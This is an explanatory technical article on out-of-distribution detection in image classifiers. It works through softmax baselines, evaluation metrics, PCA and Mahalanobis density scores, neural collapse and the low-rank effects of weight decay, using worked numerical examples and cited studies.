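# Low-dimensional structure in neural network activations and density-based detection of out-of-distribution inputs

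## Activation vectors, unusual inputs and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained neural network does not resemble the network's training data. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes will assign one of them to any picture, even an X-ray or a scanned page, and its output often gives no sign of a problem. Many detectors therefore use the network's internal numbers instead of its output. One family fits a probability density to the numbers that ordinary inputs produce, and flags a new input if its numbers are improbable under that density. Each input produces hundreds or thousands of these numbers, but for ordinary inputs most of the variation lies in few directions. Which directions a detector keeps, and how many, affects both how well it can estimate the density and what kinds of unusual input it can catch. Valdenegro-Toro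 (2026) calls the task "not a solved problem" in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes.

### From an image to a list of probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels high and 32 wide, as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. An image classifier passes these numbers through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Near the end of ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers of weights, a layer produces 512 small grids of numbers. The network then averages each grid to a single number, which leaves 512 numbers.

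That list is the image's activation vector at the last hidden layer, which many papers call a feature vector. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Its width, written *d*, is the number of entries, here 512. We can picture each image as a point in a space with 512 axes.

A final layer turns the activation vector *h* into one score per class. These scores are the logits:

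$$l = W^{\top}h + b$$

Here *W* is a table of weights with one column per class and *b* is a list of offsets. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the softmax probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

Both steps lose information. Converting logits to percentages loses their overall level, so logits of 104, 102 and 100 would give the same three percentages. Reducing 512 numbers to ten logits loses far more, because the activation vector can move in at least 502 perpendicular directions without changing any logit. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) make this loss their main argument for detectors that use the activation vector itself.

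### Inputs from elsewhere

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, also requires the two sources to have practically no overlap. A photo of a car is OOD for an animal classifier. Borderline cases are less settled. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution for a dog classifier, because the correct label is still one of the classifier's options, whereas Valdenegro-Toro would call a dog of a breed missing from the training set OOD.

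Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes closely and far-OOD inputs hardly at all. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), draws the line by saying that near-OOD images differ from the training images only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also differ visibly in style. Five image collections recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck.
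- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of small photographs of digits on buildings.
- LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) consists of photographs of scenes, which experimenters crop or shrink to the CIFAR size.
- ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and its usual version, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

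For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near OOD and SVHN is far OOD. Zhang and colleagues leave out the shrunken LSUN images because resizing left artefacts that make detection trivial, so high scores on them in older papers are somewhat suspect. ImageNet has a thousand classes, which makes it hard to judge what counts as "similar", so Zhang and colleagues group its test sets by how poorly existing detectors perform on them. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet by construction.

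### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence is its largest softmax probability, and ordinary training does nothing to make it drop for unfamiliar inputs. The probabilities sum to one over the known classes, with none reserved for "none of these". Training also rewards only features that separate the known classes from one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If part of the picture happens to match a feature that tells cats from dogs, the classifier can return a confident "cat", although the airplane looks like neither. Wang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a model trained on nothing related to crabs confidently labels a picture of a crab as "clapping".

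*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network drives the softmax probability of the top class towards 100%. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays inside one region, where the gap between the top logit and the others grows linearly with α. The proof relies on the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in a region.

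Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so images cannot be scaled without limit. Their measurements on images are less extreme, but confidence on unfamiliar inputs was still worryingly high. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on SVHN digits and 83% on smoothed random noise.

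### The softmax baseline and two ways to grade it

But those averages do differ, and the oldest standard detector relies on the difference. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed treating an input as suspect when its maximum softmax probability is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

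Like nearly every later method, the baseline yields a score, and someone must pick a threshold above which an input counts as OOD. Suppose a detector gives ten inputs these anomaly scores, where higher means more unusual:

- in-distribution: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8
- OOD: 4, 6, 7, 9, 10

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks inputs, without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Pairing each of the five OOD inputs with each of the five in-distribution inputs gives 25 pairs. The OOD input with score 4 ranks above three of the in-distribution inputs, those with scores 6 and 7 rank above four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 rank above all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs,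 which gives an AUROC of 84%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. With only five ordinary inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 8. The OOD inputs with scores 4, 6 and 7 are then accepted, and the FPR95 is 60%. Most of that is due to the one ordinary input that scored 8. If it had scored 5.5, the AUROC would have risen modestly, to 92%, while the FPR95 would have dropped to 20%.

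The metric's name has two meanings, depending on which inputs a paper treats as positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses in-distribution inputs, which gives the definition above, and most papers follow it. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. Under their convention, the same name means the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is 40% in the toy list. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

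Hendrycks and Gimpel's own results show why a ranking can succeed where the raw number misleads. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which looks hopeless, but real digits mostly scored higher still and the AUROC was 90%. On harder tests the baseline does less well. Zhang and colleagues measured these AUROC values for it, in percent, with a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR rows and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

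| Training data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 85.2 |

Far inputs are not always easier to detect, and on CIFAR-100 they were harder. Outside everyday photographs, the baseline can fail outright. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, report that its average AUROC was 73.1% on industrial images and 57.8% on medical ones. On one medical task, built on video from inside the body, it was 40.0%, which is below chance, meaning that an OOD image usually got higher confidence than an in-distribution one.

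Detectors look worse by FPR95 than by AUROC, even on familiar data. When Hein and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against SVHN, confidence reached an AUROC of 85%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the SVHN house numbers. Li and colleagues tested the softmax baseline and three closely related methods on 14 ImageNet models and found an average FPR95 above 60%.

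### A cloud of points and its principal components

The baseline uses only the information left after the two lossy steps from activation vector to probabilities. A detector that works directly on activation vectors needs a description of where ordinary vectors lie, and the simplest useful one is their mean and covariance matrix.

Imagine a network of width 2 and four ordinary inputs with activation vectors (9, 7), (3, 1), (7, 3) and (5, 5). Their mean is (6, 4). Subtracting it leaves the deviations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of the first entry is its average squared deviation, (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second entry has the same variance. Their covariance is the average product of the two deviations, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the two entries tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

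$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is nine times as long and points the same way. Multiplying it by (1, −1) leaves that vector unchanged. A vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. So this cloud has a variance of 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one, or standard deviations of 3 and 1.

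Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these perpendicular directions, called the principal components, and orders them by decreasing variance. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the first component accounts for nine tenths of the total variance.

At width 512 the arithmetic is the same with a 512 × 512 matrix. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a detector uses it. The detector computes the mean and covariance matrix of the training images' activation vectors and keeps the first *k* eigenvectors of that matrix, where *k* is called the retained dimension. These eigenvectors span the principal subspace. For a new input, the detector subtracts the mean from the activation vector and projects the result onto this subspace. The part left out by the projection is the residual, and its length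 is the reconstruction error.

The toy cloud shows why the choice of *k* matters. Suppose we keep one component and get a new activation vector (9, 1). Its deviation from the mean is (3, −3), which lies entirely along the discarded direction. Its projection therefore lands exactly on the mean, and no input could look more ordinary from its projection alone. But its reconstruction error is √18, about 4.2, which is three times the largest error among the four ordinary points.

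### Improbability as an anomaly score

A probability density is the amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume around a point. It can exceed one, so it is not a probability. Valdenegro-Toro gives the negative logarithm of the density as the natural anomaly score, which is higher where the density is lower.

The most familiar density is the Gaussian, or bell curve. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are a point's deviations along the two principal components and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ the eigenvalues, the score is

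$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_1^2}{\lambda_1} + \frac{t_2^2}{\lambda_2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\lambda_1\lambda_2) + \log 2\pi$$

The bracket is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean after the offset along each principal direction is divided by the standard deviation there. The original point (9, 7) and the new point (9, 1) both lie 4.2 from the mean in ordinary distance, but the first gets a score of 3.9 and the second 11.9, which makes the new point about 3,000 times less probable. A first entry of 9 and a second entry of 1 both occur among the original points, so checking each entry separately would miss the unusual combination.

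However well a density is fitted in hundreds of dimensions, it can detect unusual inputs only if their activation vectors differ from those of ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' activation vectors fell largely among the cats', and a detector using the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

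The score itself also calls for caution. A low density means that an input is rare among ordinary inputs, but the detector's user wants to know whether it came from somewhere else, which also depends on how common such inputs are elsewhere. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary data that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data that follow an equally wide one centred on 2. Working through the example gives an AUROC of 85.5% when inputs are scored by the true density of the ordinary data, and 92.1% when they are scored by a badly wrong density, the same bell curve centred far to the left. The wrong density gives a higher AUROC because it ranks inputs by how far right they lie. This ranking builds in the side from which the OOD inputs come, which no one could learn from the ordinary data alone.

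## Why trained activations occupy few directions

At least three things could concentrate a network's activation vectors in few directions. Images may vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. A classifier may need only a few directions to tell its classes apart. The training method may also favour weights that pass on only a few directions. These causes can operate at once, but experiments can partly separate them.

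### Images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels

Moving a lamp or turning a cat's head changes thousands of pixels together, so photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that ImageNet has about 50 effective dimensions.

Data that varies in only a few ways does not by itself put the activations into few principal components. Points on a circle differ only in their angle, yet they spread over two dimensions, and a curve that keeps bending can spread over all 512. PCA finds only flat subspaces, so a network would also have to flatten the data. The data cannot explain any narrowing during training either, because the images stay the same throughout.

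Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial task that removes this cause. Each class label expands into one of *m* pairs of high-level symbols, each of those symbols expands into one of *m* pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on for *L* levels. Pairs that stand for the same higher-level symbol are synonyms, and swapping one for another never changes the class. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, *m* = 8 and *L* = 3, the inputs are strings of eight symbols, and all 8⁸ strings (about 16.8 million) are possible, so the inputs have no low-dimensional shape to exploit.

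Deep networks still learned compact descriptions of these data. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep convolutional network needs roughly (number of classes) × *mᴸ* training examples, or 4,096 here. With about that many examples, the second and later layers stopped responding to swaps between lowest-level synonyms. The experiment measured insensitivity rather than counting principal components, but variation that a layer ignores adds no variance to its activations. So low-dimensional data may help a network, but it can discard much of the variation in its inputs even when the data are not low-dimensional.

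### A classifier with C classes needs C − 1 directions

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so in a network with *C* classes they depend only on the *C* − 1 differences between the first logit and each of the others. Each difference is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activation vector plus a constant. The probabilities of a ten-class network whose last hidden layer has width 512 therefore depend on at most nine directions in that layer.

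The final layer can therefore ignore the 503 unused directions, but the activations may still vary in them. A network could classify perfectly well even with a lot of this irrelevant variation, so whether training removes it is an empirical question.

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) followed the last hidden layer through very long training runs. They trained three types of image network on seven image collections, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training images). Most of these networks classified nearly every training image correctly well before the end. The weights kept changing anyway, because the loss falls as long as the probability of the correct class can move closer to 100%. During this late phase the activations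 approached a very regular arrangement, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. It has four properties:

1. **Variability collapse (NC1).** The activation vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. **Equal spacing (NC2).** Measured from the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with the angles as wide as possible. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame. For three classes it is an equilateral triangle, and for four a regular tetrahedron.
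3. **Self-duality (NC3).** The final layer's weight vector for each class comes to point the same way as that class's mean.
4. **Nearest class mean (NC4).** The network comes to choose whichever class has the closest mean.

Properties 3 and 4 largely follow from properties 1 and 2. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the activations have fully collapsed into equally spaced points, the best linear classifier on top of them has properties 3 and 4, under either squared error or the usual cross-entropy loss.

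To measure the first property, they split the covariance matrix into two parts. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ describes the scatter of activation vectors around their own class means, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ describes the scatter of the class means around the overall mean. The two add up to the total covariance. The variance ratio is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

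where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. In effect, the formula takes each direction in which the class means differ, divides the within-class variance there by the between-class variance, adds the results and divides by *C*. A value near zero means tight, well-separated classes.

The ratio leaves out some scatter that matters for anomaly detection. Between-class variance is zero in directions where the class means do not differ, so the pseudoinverse drops those directions and the ratio does not count any scatter in them. A ten-class network could have a tiny ratio and still scatter its activations over the 503 dropped directions, so a low ratio alone does not prove that the activations are low-dimensional.

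Nonlinear layers seem to help concentrate activations in a few directions. In *Flat oceans* (2026), small MNIST networks developed concentrated activations during training with each of three nonlinear functions. A control network without a nonlinearity received the same digits but showed no comparable concentration, which is further evidence that the data alone don't cause it.

### Why complete collapse leaves C − 1 dimensions

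Suppose that each of the *C* classes has the same number of training images, and let $m_c$ be the mean activation of class *c* minus the overall mean. These centred means sum to zero, so each one is the negative of the sum of the others, and together they span at most *C* − 1 dimensions.

Equal spacing makes the number exactly *C* − 1. Let every centred mean have length *a* and every pair have the same inner product *q*. The inner product of $m_1$ with the sum of all the means is zero, so

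$$a^2 + (C-1)\,q = 0, \qquad q = -\frac{a^2}{C-1}$$

The cosine of the angle between any two means is therefore −1/(*C* − 1). The total variance of the means is *a*², and by symmetry each of *C* − 1 directions has variance *a*²/(*C* − 1). Under complete variability collapse the within-class covariance is zero, so these variances are the only non-zero eigenvalues of the whole covariance matrix. In a 512-dimensional space, the activations vary along 9 dimensions for ten classes and 99 for a hundred.

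A three-class network of width 3 shows the pattern in numbers. Let the activations collapse onto the class means (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). The overall mean is (2, 2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Each has length √6, and each pair has inner product −3, so the cosine is −3/6 = −1/2 and the angle is 120°. Averaging the products of their entries gives the covariance matrix

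$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix triples the vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) and maps (1, 1, 1) to zero, so its eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0. The activations all lie in a plane, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and do not vary along (1, 1, 1).

### Training with weight decay favours low-rank weights

The remaining cause lies in the training method. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can span. The matrix

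$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank one. It turns (3, 3) into (6, 6) and (3, −3) into (0, 0), so everything along the falling diagonal disappears. Real weight matrices are rarely this extreme. A matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by factors known as its singular values, and a matrix is approximately low-rank if most of these factors are close to zero.

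Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each small batch of training examples, and weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) proved that the combination pushes weight matrices towards low rank. The proof is short:

- In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which has rank at most one. A batch of *B* examples therefore changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most *B*.
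- With learning rate μ and weight decay λ, each update first multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ.
- After *n* updates, the weights consist of the old matrix times (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ, which is tiny for large *n*, plus recent changes with a total rank of at most *nB*.

It follows that, late in training, each fully connected weight matrix lies within a relative error ε of a matrix with rank at most

$$r = \frac{B \log(2/\varepsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}$$

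For a convolutional layer, the bound is multiplied by the number of image patches the layer processes. The theorem assumes that μλ is below 0.5 and that the ratio of the weight matrix's sizes at successive steps tends to one. It does not require the linear layers, special data or perfectly optimised network that earlier theorems relied on.

The theorem explains why the rank falls, but its bound is too loose to show much about the effect's size. Galanti and colleagues tested it on a network 10,000 units wide, with batches of six and strong weight decay. At an error of 0.3 the formula gives a rank of about 7,100, and at 0.1 it exceeds the width. With settings more usual for CIFAR-10 (batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005), it gives more than two million, which does not constrain a layer of width 512.

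The experiments are more persuasive. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and several other networks, changing one setting at a time, and estimated rank by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank, as the formula predicts. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected it. Chen, Yi and Yang also found weight decay necessary for low rank in *Towards Better Generalization* (2024). They proved that sufficient training with SGD and weight decay brings the weight matrix of a ReLU network close to rank two.

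Without weight decay, gradient descent can miss a low-rank solution even when one fits the data perfectly. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, studied ReLU networks with two layers of two units each, trained on two examples whose inputs lie more than 90° apart. A first layer of rank one can fit such data exactly, but they proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started from small weights, ends at rank two whenever it reaches a perfect fit. They also showed that deep networks tend towards low rank when they fit the data with the smallest possible weights or the widest possible margin between two classes. Weight decay encourages small weights. Several papers link weight decay to low rank, but in settings that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as idealised.

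*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) suggests that activations can concentrate in few directions even when the weights are not clearly low-rank. It reports experiments on networks that predict numbers instead of classes, trained with four strengths of weight decay, including none. Irrelevant variation in the activations shrank towards zero even without weight decay. With the strongest weight decay, it shrank in earlier layers too, and only that setting aligned the activations with the weights and produced clearly low-rank weights. Weight decay therefore seems to strengthen the concentration of activations and extend it to earlier layers, though the concentration can begin without it.

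### Fewer directions than neural collapse predicts

The pressure towards low rank can work against neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) analysed a simplified model that treats the activations at some deep layer as free variables and optimises them together with the weights of the last few layers, with a penalty on the size of both. With at least four such layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, collapse across all of these layers with equally spaced class means does not minimise the penalised loss.

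The lower-rank alternative assigns each class to a pair of items. Five items form ten pairs, so ten classes need only five independent directions in the intermediate layers. Full collapse would use ten in this model, which has no offsets. In general, the number of directions needed grows with the square root of the number of classes. The last ReLU then expands the five directions back into ten, which lets the final layer separate all the classes. Shrinking each class onto its mean remains optimal because it also lowers the rank.

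When Súkeník and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers led to very low-rank solutions, while the opposite settings often led to ordinary neural collapse. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the theory to the cross-entropy loss. They argue that training usually finds neural collapse solutions because they are more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives, even though they are not optimal. So *C* − 1 is a good estimate of the number of directions the last hidden layer uses after long training, but a deep layer before it may use fewer.

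### A sudden drop at one deep layer

Low-rank weights may also explain how unusual inputs become distinguishable from ordinary ones. Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues (2024) examined this layer by layer in *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks*. They trained VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 image networks on CIFAR-10, ten times each from different random starting weights, for up to 1,200 epochs with weight decay. They then fed in CIFAR-100 as near OOD, and SVHN and MNIST as far OOD.

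Uematsu and colleagues computed the stable rank of the weight matrix and of the within-class covariance matrix of the activations at every layer. Stable rank is a version of rank that very small singular values hardly affect. Both stable ranks rose through the early layers as the layers grew wider, then fell abruptly at nearly the same deep layer. The researchers call this the transition layer and marked its position by hand. It usually came just after the last pooling step that shrinks the image grids, not counting the final averaging. The drop appeared in all four networks, and also in a VGG-13 trained on SVHN or MNIST.

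Before the transition, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean varied widely across layers and OOD collections, although some early layers detected the far-OOD images extremely well. After the transition, it was consistently high for all three collections and changed little with depth. It steadied most clearly for CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three. Near the output of VGG-13, the AUROC was 89.8% for CIFAR-100, 94.8% for SVHN and 93.6% for MNIST.

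Uematsu and colleagues explain this with the kind of erasure shown in the rank-one example above. Training shapes the weights to pass on only the few directions that hold most of the content of CIFAR-10 images, so these images keep most of their information, like the vector (3, 3). An OOD image has much of its content in directions that the weights suppress, like (3, −3), and loses most of what distinguishes it. What remains is mainly what all images in its dataset share, such as the presence of a digit, which Uematsu and colleagues call dataset bias.

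The best support comes from a test that added random noise, a tenth as long as the activation vector, at one layer and measured the relative change at a later one. When the layers were on opposite sides of the transition, activations changed much less for ordinary images (CIFAR-10) than for OOD images (CIFAR-100). When both layers were on the same side, the difference was small. The low-rank layers therefore filter out noise around ordinary images while preserving the images themselves, but they leave little of an OOD image's signal to stand out from the noise. Consistent with this, the similarity between layers' activations fell more sharply at the transition for OOD images than for ordinary ones.

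The evidence for dataset bias is weaker. If dataset bias dominates, the network should assign most images in an OOD dataset to the same few classes. Uematsu and colleagues measured this imbalance by calculating the share of images assigned to each of the ten classes, then dividing the standard deviation of the shares by their mean. The result is 0 if the shares are equal and 3 if every image is assigned to one class. VGG-13 scored 0.01 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.52 on CIFAR-100, 1.32 on SVHN and 1.54 on MNIST. But SVHN and MNIST contain images of digits, which look alike, so almost any classifier would probably assign them to a few classes, whatever the rank of its weights.

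The study is correlational because it did not compare otherwise identical networks with different ranks, but other work points the same way. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) links low-rank weights in deep, wide networks to an upper limit on the size of activations for OOD inputs. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) found that the average OOD activation vector becomes nearly perpendicular to the class means during training.

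### A detector built on the weights

Uematsu and colleagues turned their account into a detector that needs no covariance matrix. It works in four steps:

1. Decompose a layer's weight matrix into its singular values and the input directions that belong to them.
2. Discard every direction whose singular value is below a threshold, typically about 1% of the largest.
3. Project a new input's activation vector onto the remaining directions.
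4. Divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole vector, and flag the input if the result is small.

An earlier detector, NuSA, uses the same ratio but keeps all the weight directions. For VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC values in percent were:

| Score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.6 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 94.8 | 93.6 |
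| Projection, all directions (NuSA) | 70 | 62 | 47 |
| Projection, weak directions removed | 90.1 | 96.0 | 97.8 |

Removing the weak directions turns NuSA from a poor and erratic detector into a good one. A direction with a tiny singular value contributes almost nothing to the layer's output, yet NuSA gives it as much weight as the strongest direction. The new detector's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance is clear for MNIST but only 0.3 points for CIFAR-100. The ranking was the same with ResNet-18. When ResNet-18 was trained on SVHN, the two methods were practically tied on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the new detector needs less computation because it requires no pass through the training data and keeps only about as many directions as there are classes.

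### Collapse in practice is partial

Networks in everyday use seldom collapse as completely as the theory describes. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires prolonged training beyond zero error, although its geometric patterns begin to appear earlier.

Activations collapse less on harder tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the variance ratios in Papyan and colleagues' experiments at about 0.0001 for MNIST and above 1 for ImageNet. Even those experiments favoured collapse, because they used no data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images), which adds variation within each class. Training of ordinary length may not produce collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*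 (2025) tracked the ratio for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and for BERT, a language network, on two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four.

Collapse also occurs mainly on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 whose CIFAR-10 training activations collapsed did not show the same collapse on test images. A detector that learns its covariance from training activations can therefore underestimate how widely the activations of new ordinary inputs vary, and give those inputs anomaly scores that are too high. The difference between training and new data may be modest in a network that has not collapsed. In the ResNet-50 and BERT experiments, the ratios for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

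No clear transition appeared when Uematsu and colleagues trained the same four networks on CIFAR-100, and the stable ranks fell much less. The AUROC for far-OOD images depended strongly on the layer, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images tended to rise with depth without levelling off. They attribute this to the larger number of classes and suggest that deeper and wider networks would be needed. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

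### Little variance and no variance

Under partial collapse, activations have little variance in directions outside the span of the class means, but seldom exactly zero. Weight decay has the same effect because it shrinks old weights by a constant factor without fully removing them. The difference between small and zero variance appears negligible in PCA, but it can determine a detector's result.

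Adding independent scatter with a variance of 0.01 in every direction to the three-class example changes the spectrum from 3, 3, 0 to 3.01, 3.01, 0.01. The first two components still hold 99.8% of the variance. A new input might have the activation vector (5, 2, 2), which is the first class mean, (4, 1, 1), shifted by (1, 1, 1). Its projection onto the first two components is the same as the class mean's, so a detector that keeps only those components cannot distinguish the input from the mean of the first class.

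The input lies √3 from the mean along the third component, where the standard deviation is only 0.1. Its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean is therefore about 17.4, compared with 1.4 for the class mean. If the third variance were exactly zero, computing the distance would require dividing by zero. Software often avoids this by using the pseudoinverse, which ignores that direction, so the input's distance would drop to 1.4. A small nonzero variance therefore lets the detector measure how unusual a deviation is, provided that the variance is estimated reliably.

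Directions with little variance carry useful information in real networks. When Uematsu and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to a layer of width 512, they got the best detection by keeping around 200 to 400 dimensions, far more than the nine that complete collapse would leave for ten classes.

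## Measuring how many dimensions the activations use

We can define the number of dimensions a layer uses in several reasonable ways. We can count the directions with any variance, or only those with a lot of it, and both counts require only the spectrum. We can also estimate how many coordinates it takes to describe a curved set of points, but this requires the distances between neighbouring activation vectors, and the estimates are much harder to interpret.

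### Four numbers from one spectrum

Suppose that a layer of width 512 has nine eigenvalues of 10, twenty of 1 and 483 of 0.001. The spectrum is invented, but a partly collapsed ten-class network might look like this, with nine strong directions between the class means, some weaker variation and a faint scatter everywhere else. The total variance is 90 + 20 + 0.483 = 110.483. Four common measures give very different results:

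| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | number of $\lambda_i$ above $\tau\lambda_1$ | 512 | In how many directions is there any variance? |
| Components for a share γ of the variance | smallest $k$ with $\sum_{i \le k}\lambda_i \ge \gamma\sum_i\lambda_i$ | 24 for 95%, 29 for 99.5% | How many components must we keep to lose only a given share? |
| Participation ratio | $\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2 / \sum_i\lambda_i^2$ | 13.3 | How many equally strong directions would be as spread out? |
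| Stable rank | $\sum_i\lambda_i / \lambda_1$ | 11.0 | How many times the strongest direction's variance is the total? |

The tolerance τ in the numerical rank is tiny, say one in a million, and separates real variance from rounding error. A rank of 512 means the covariance matrix has an inverse, so a detector can compute a Mahalanobis distance using every direction. The rank also depends on the sample size, because *N* activation vectors vary in at most *N* − 1 directions. With 300 images, the rank could be at most 299.

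The share of variance kept measures the reconstruction error, because the discarded variance equals the average squared length of the residual. But the number of components needed can change greatly with the threshold. In this spectrum, keeping 99.5% of the variance takes 29 components and keeping 99.9% takes 402, because each low-variance direction adds so little.

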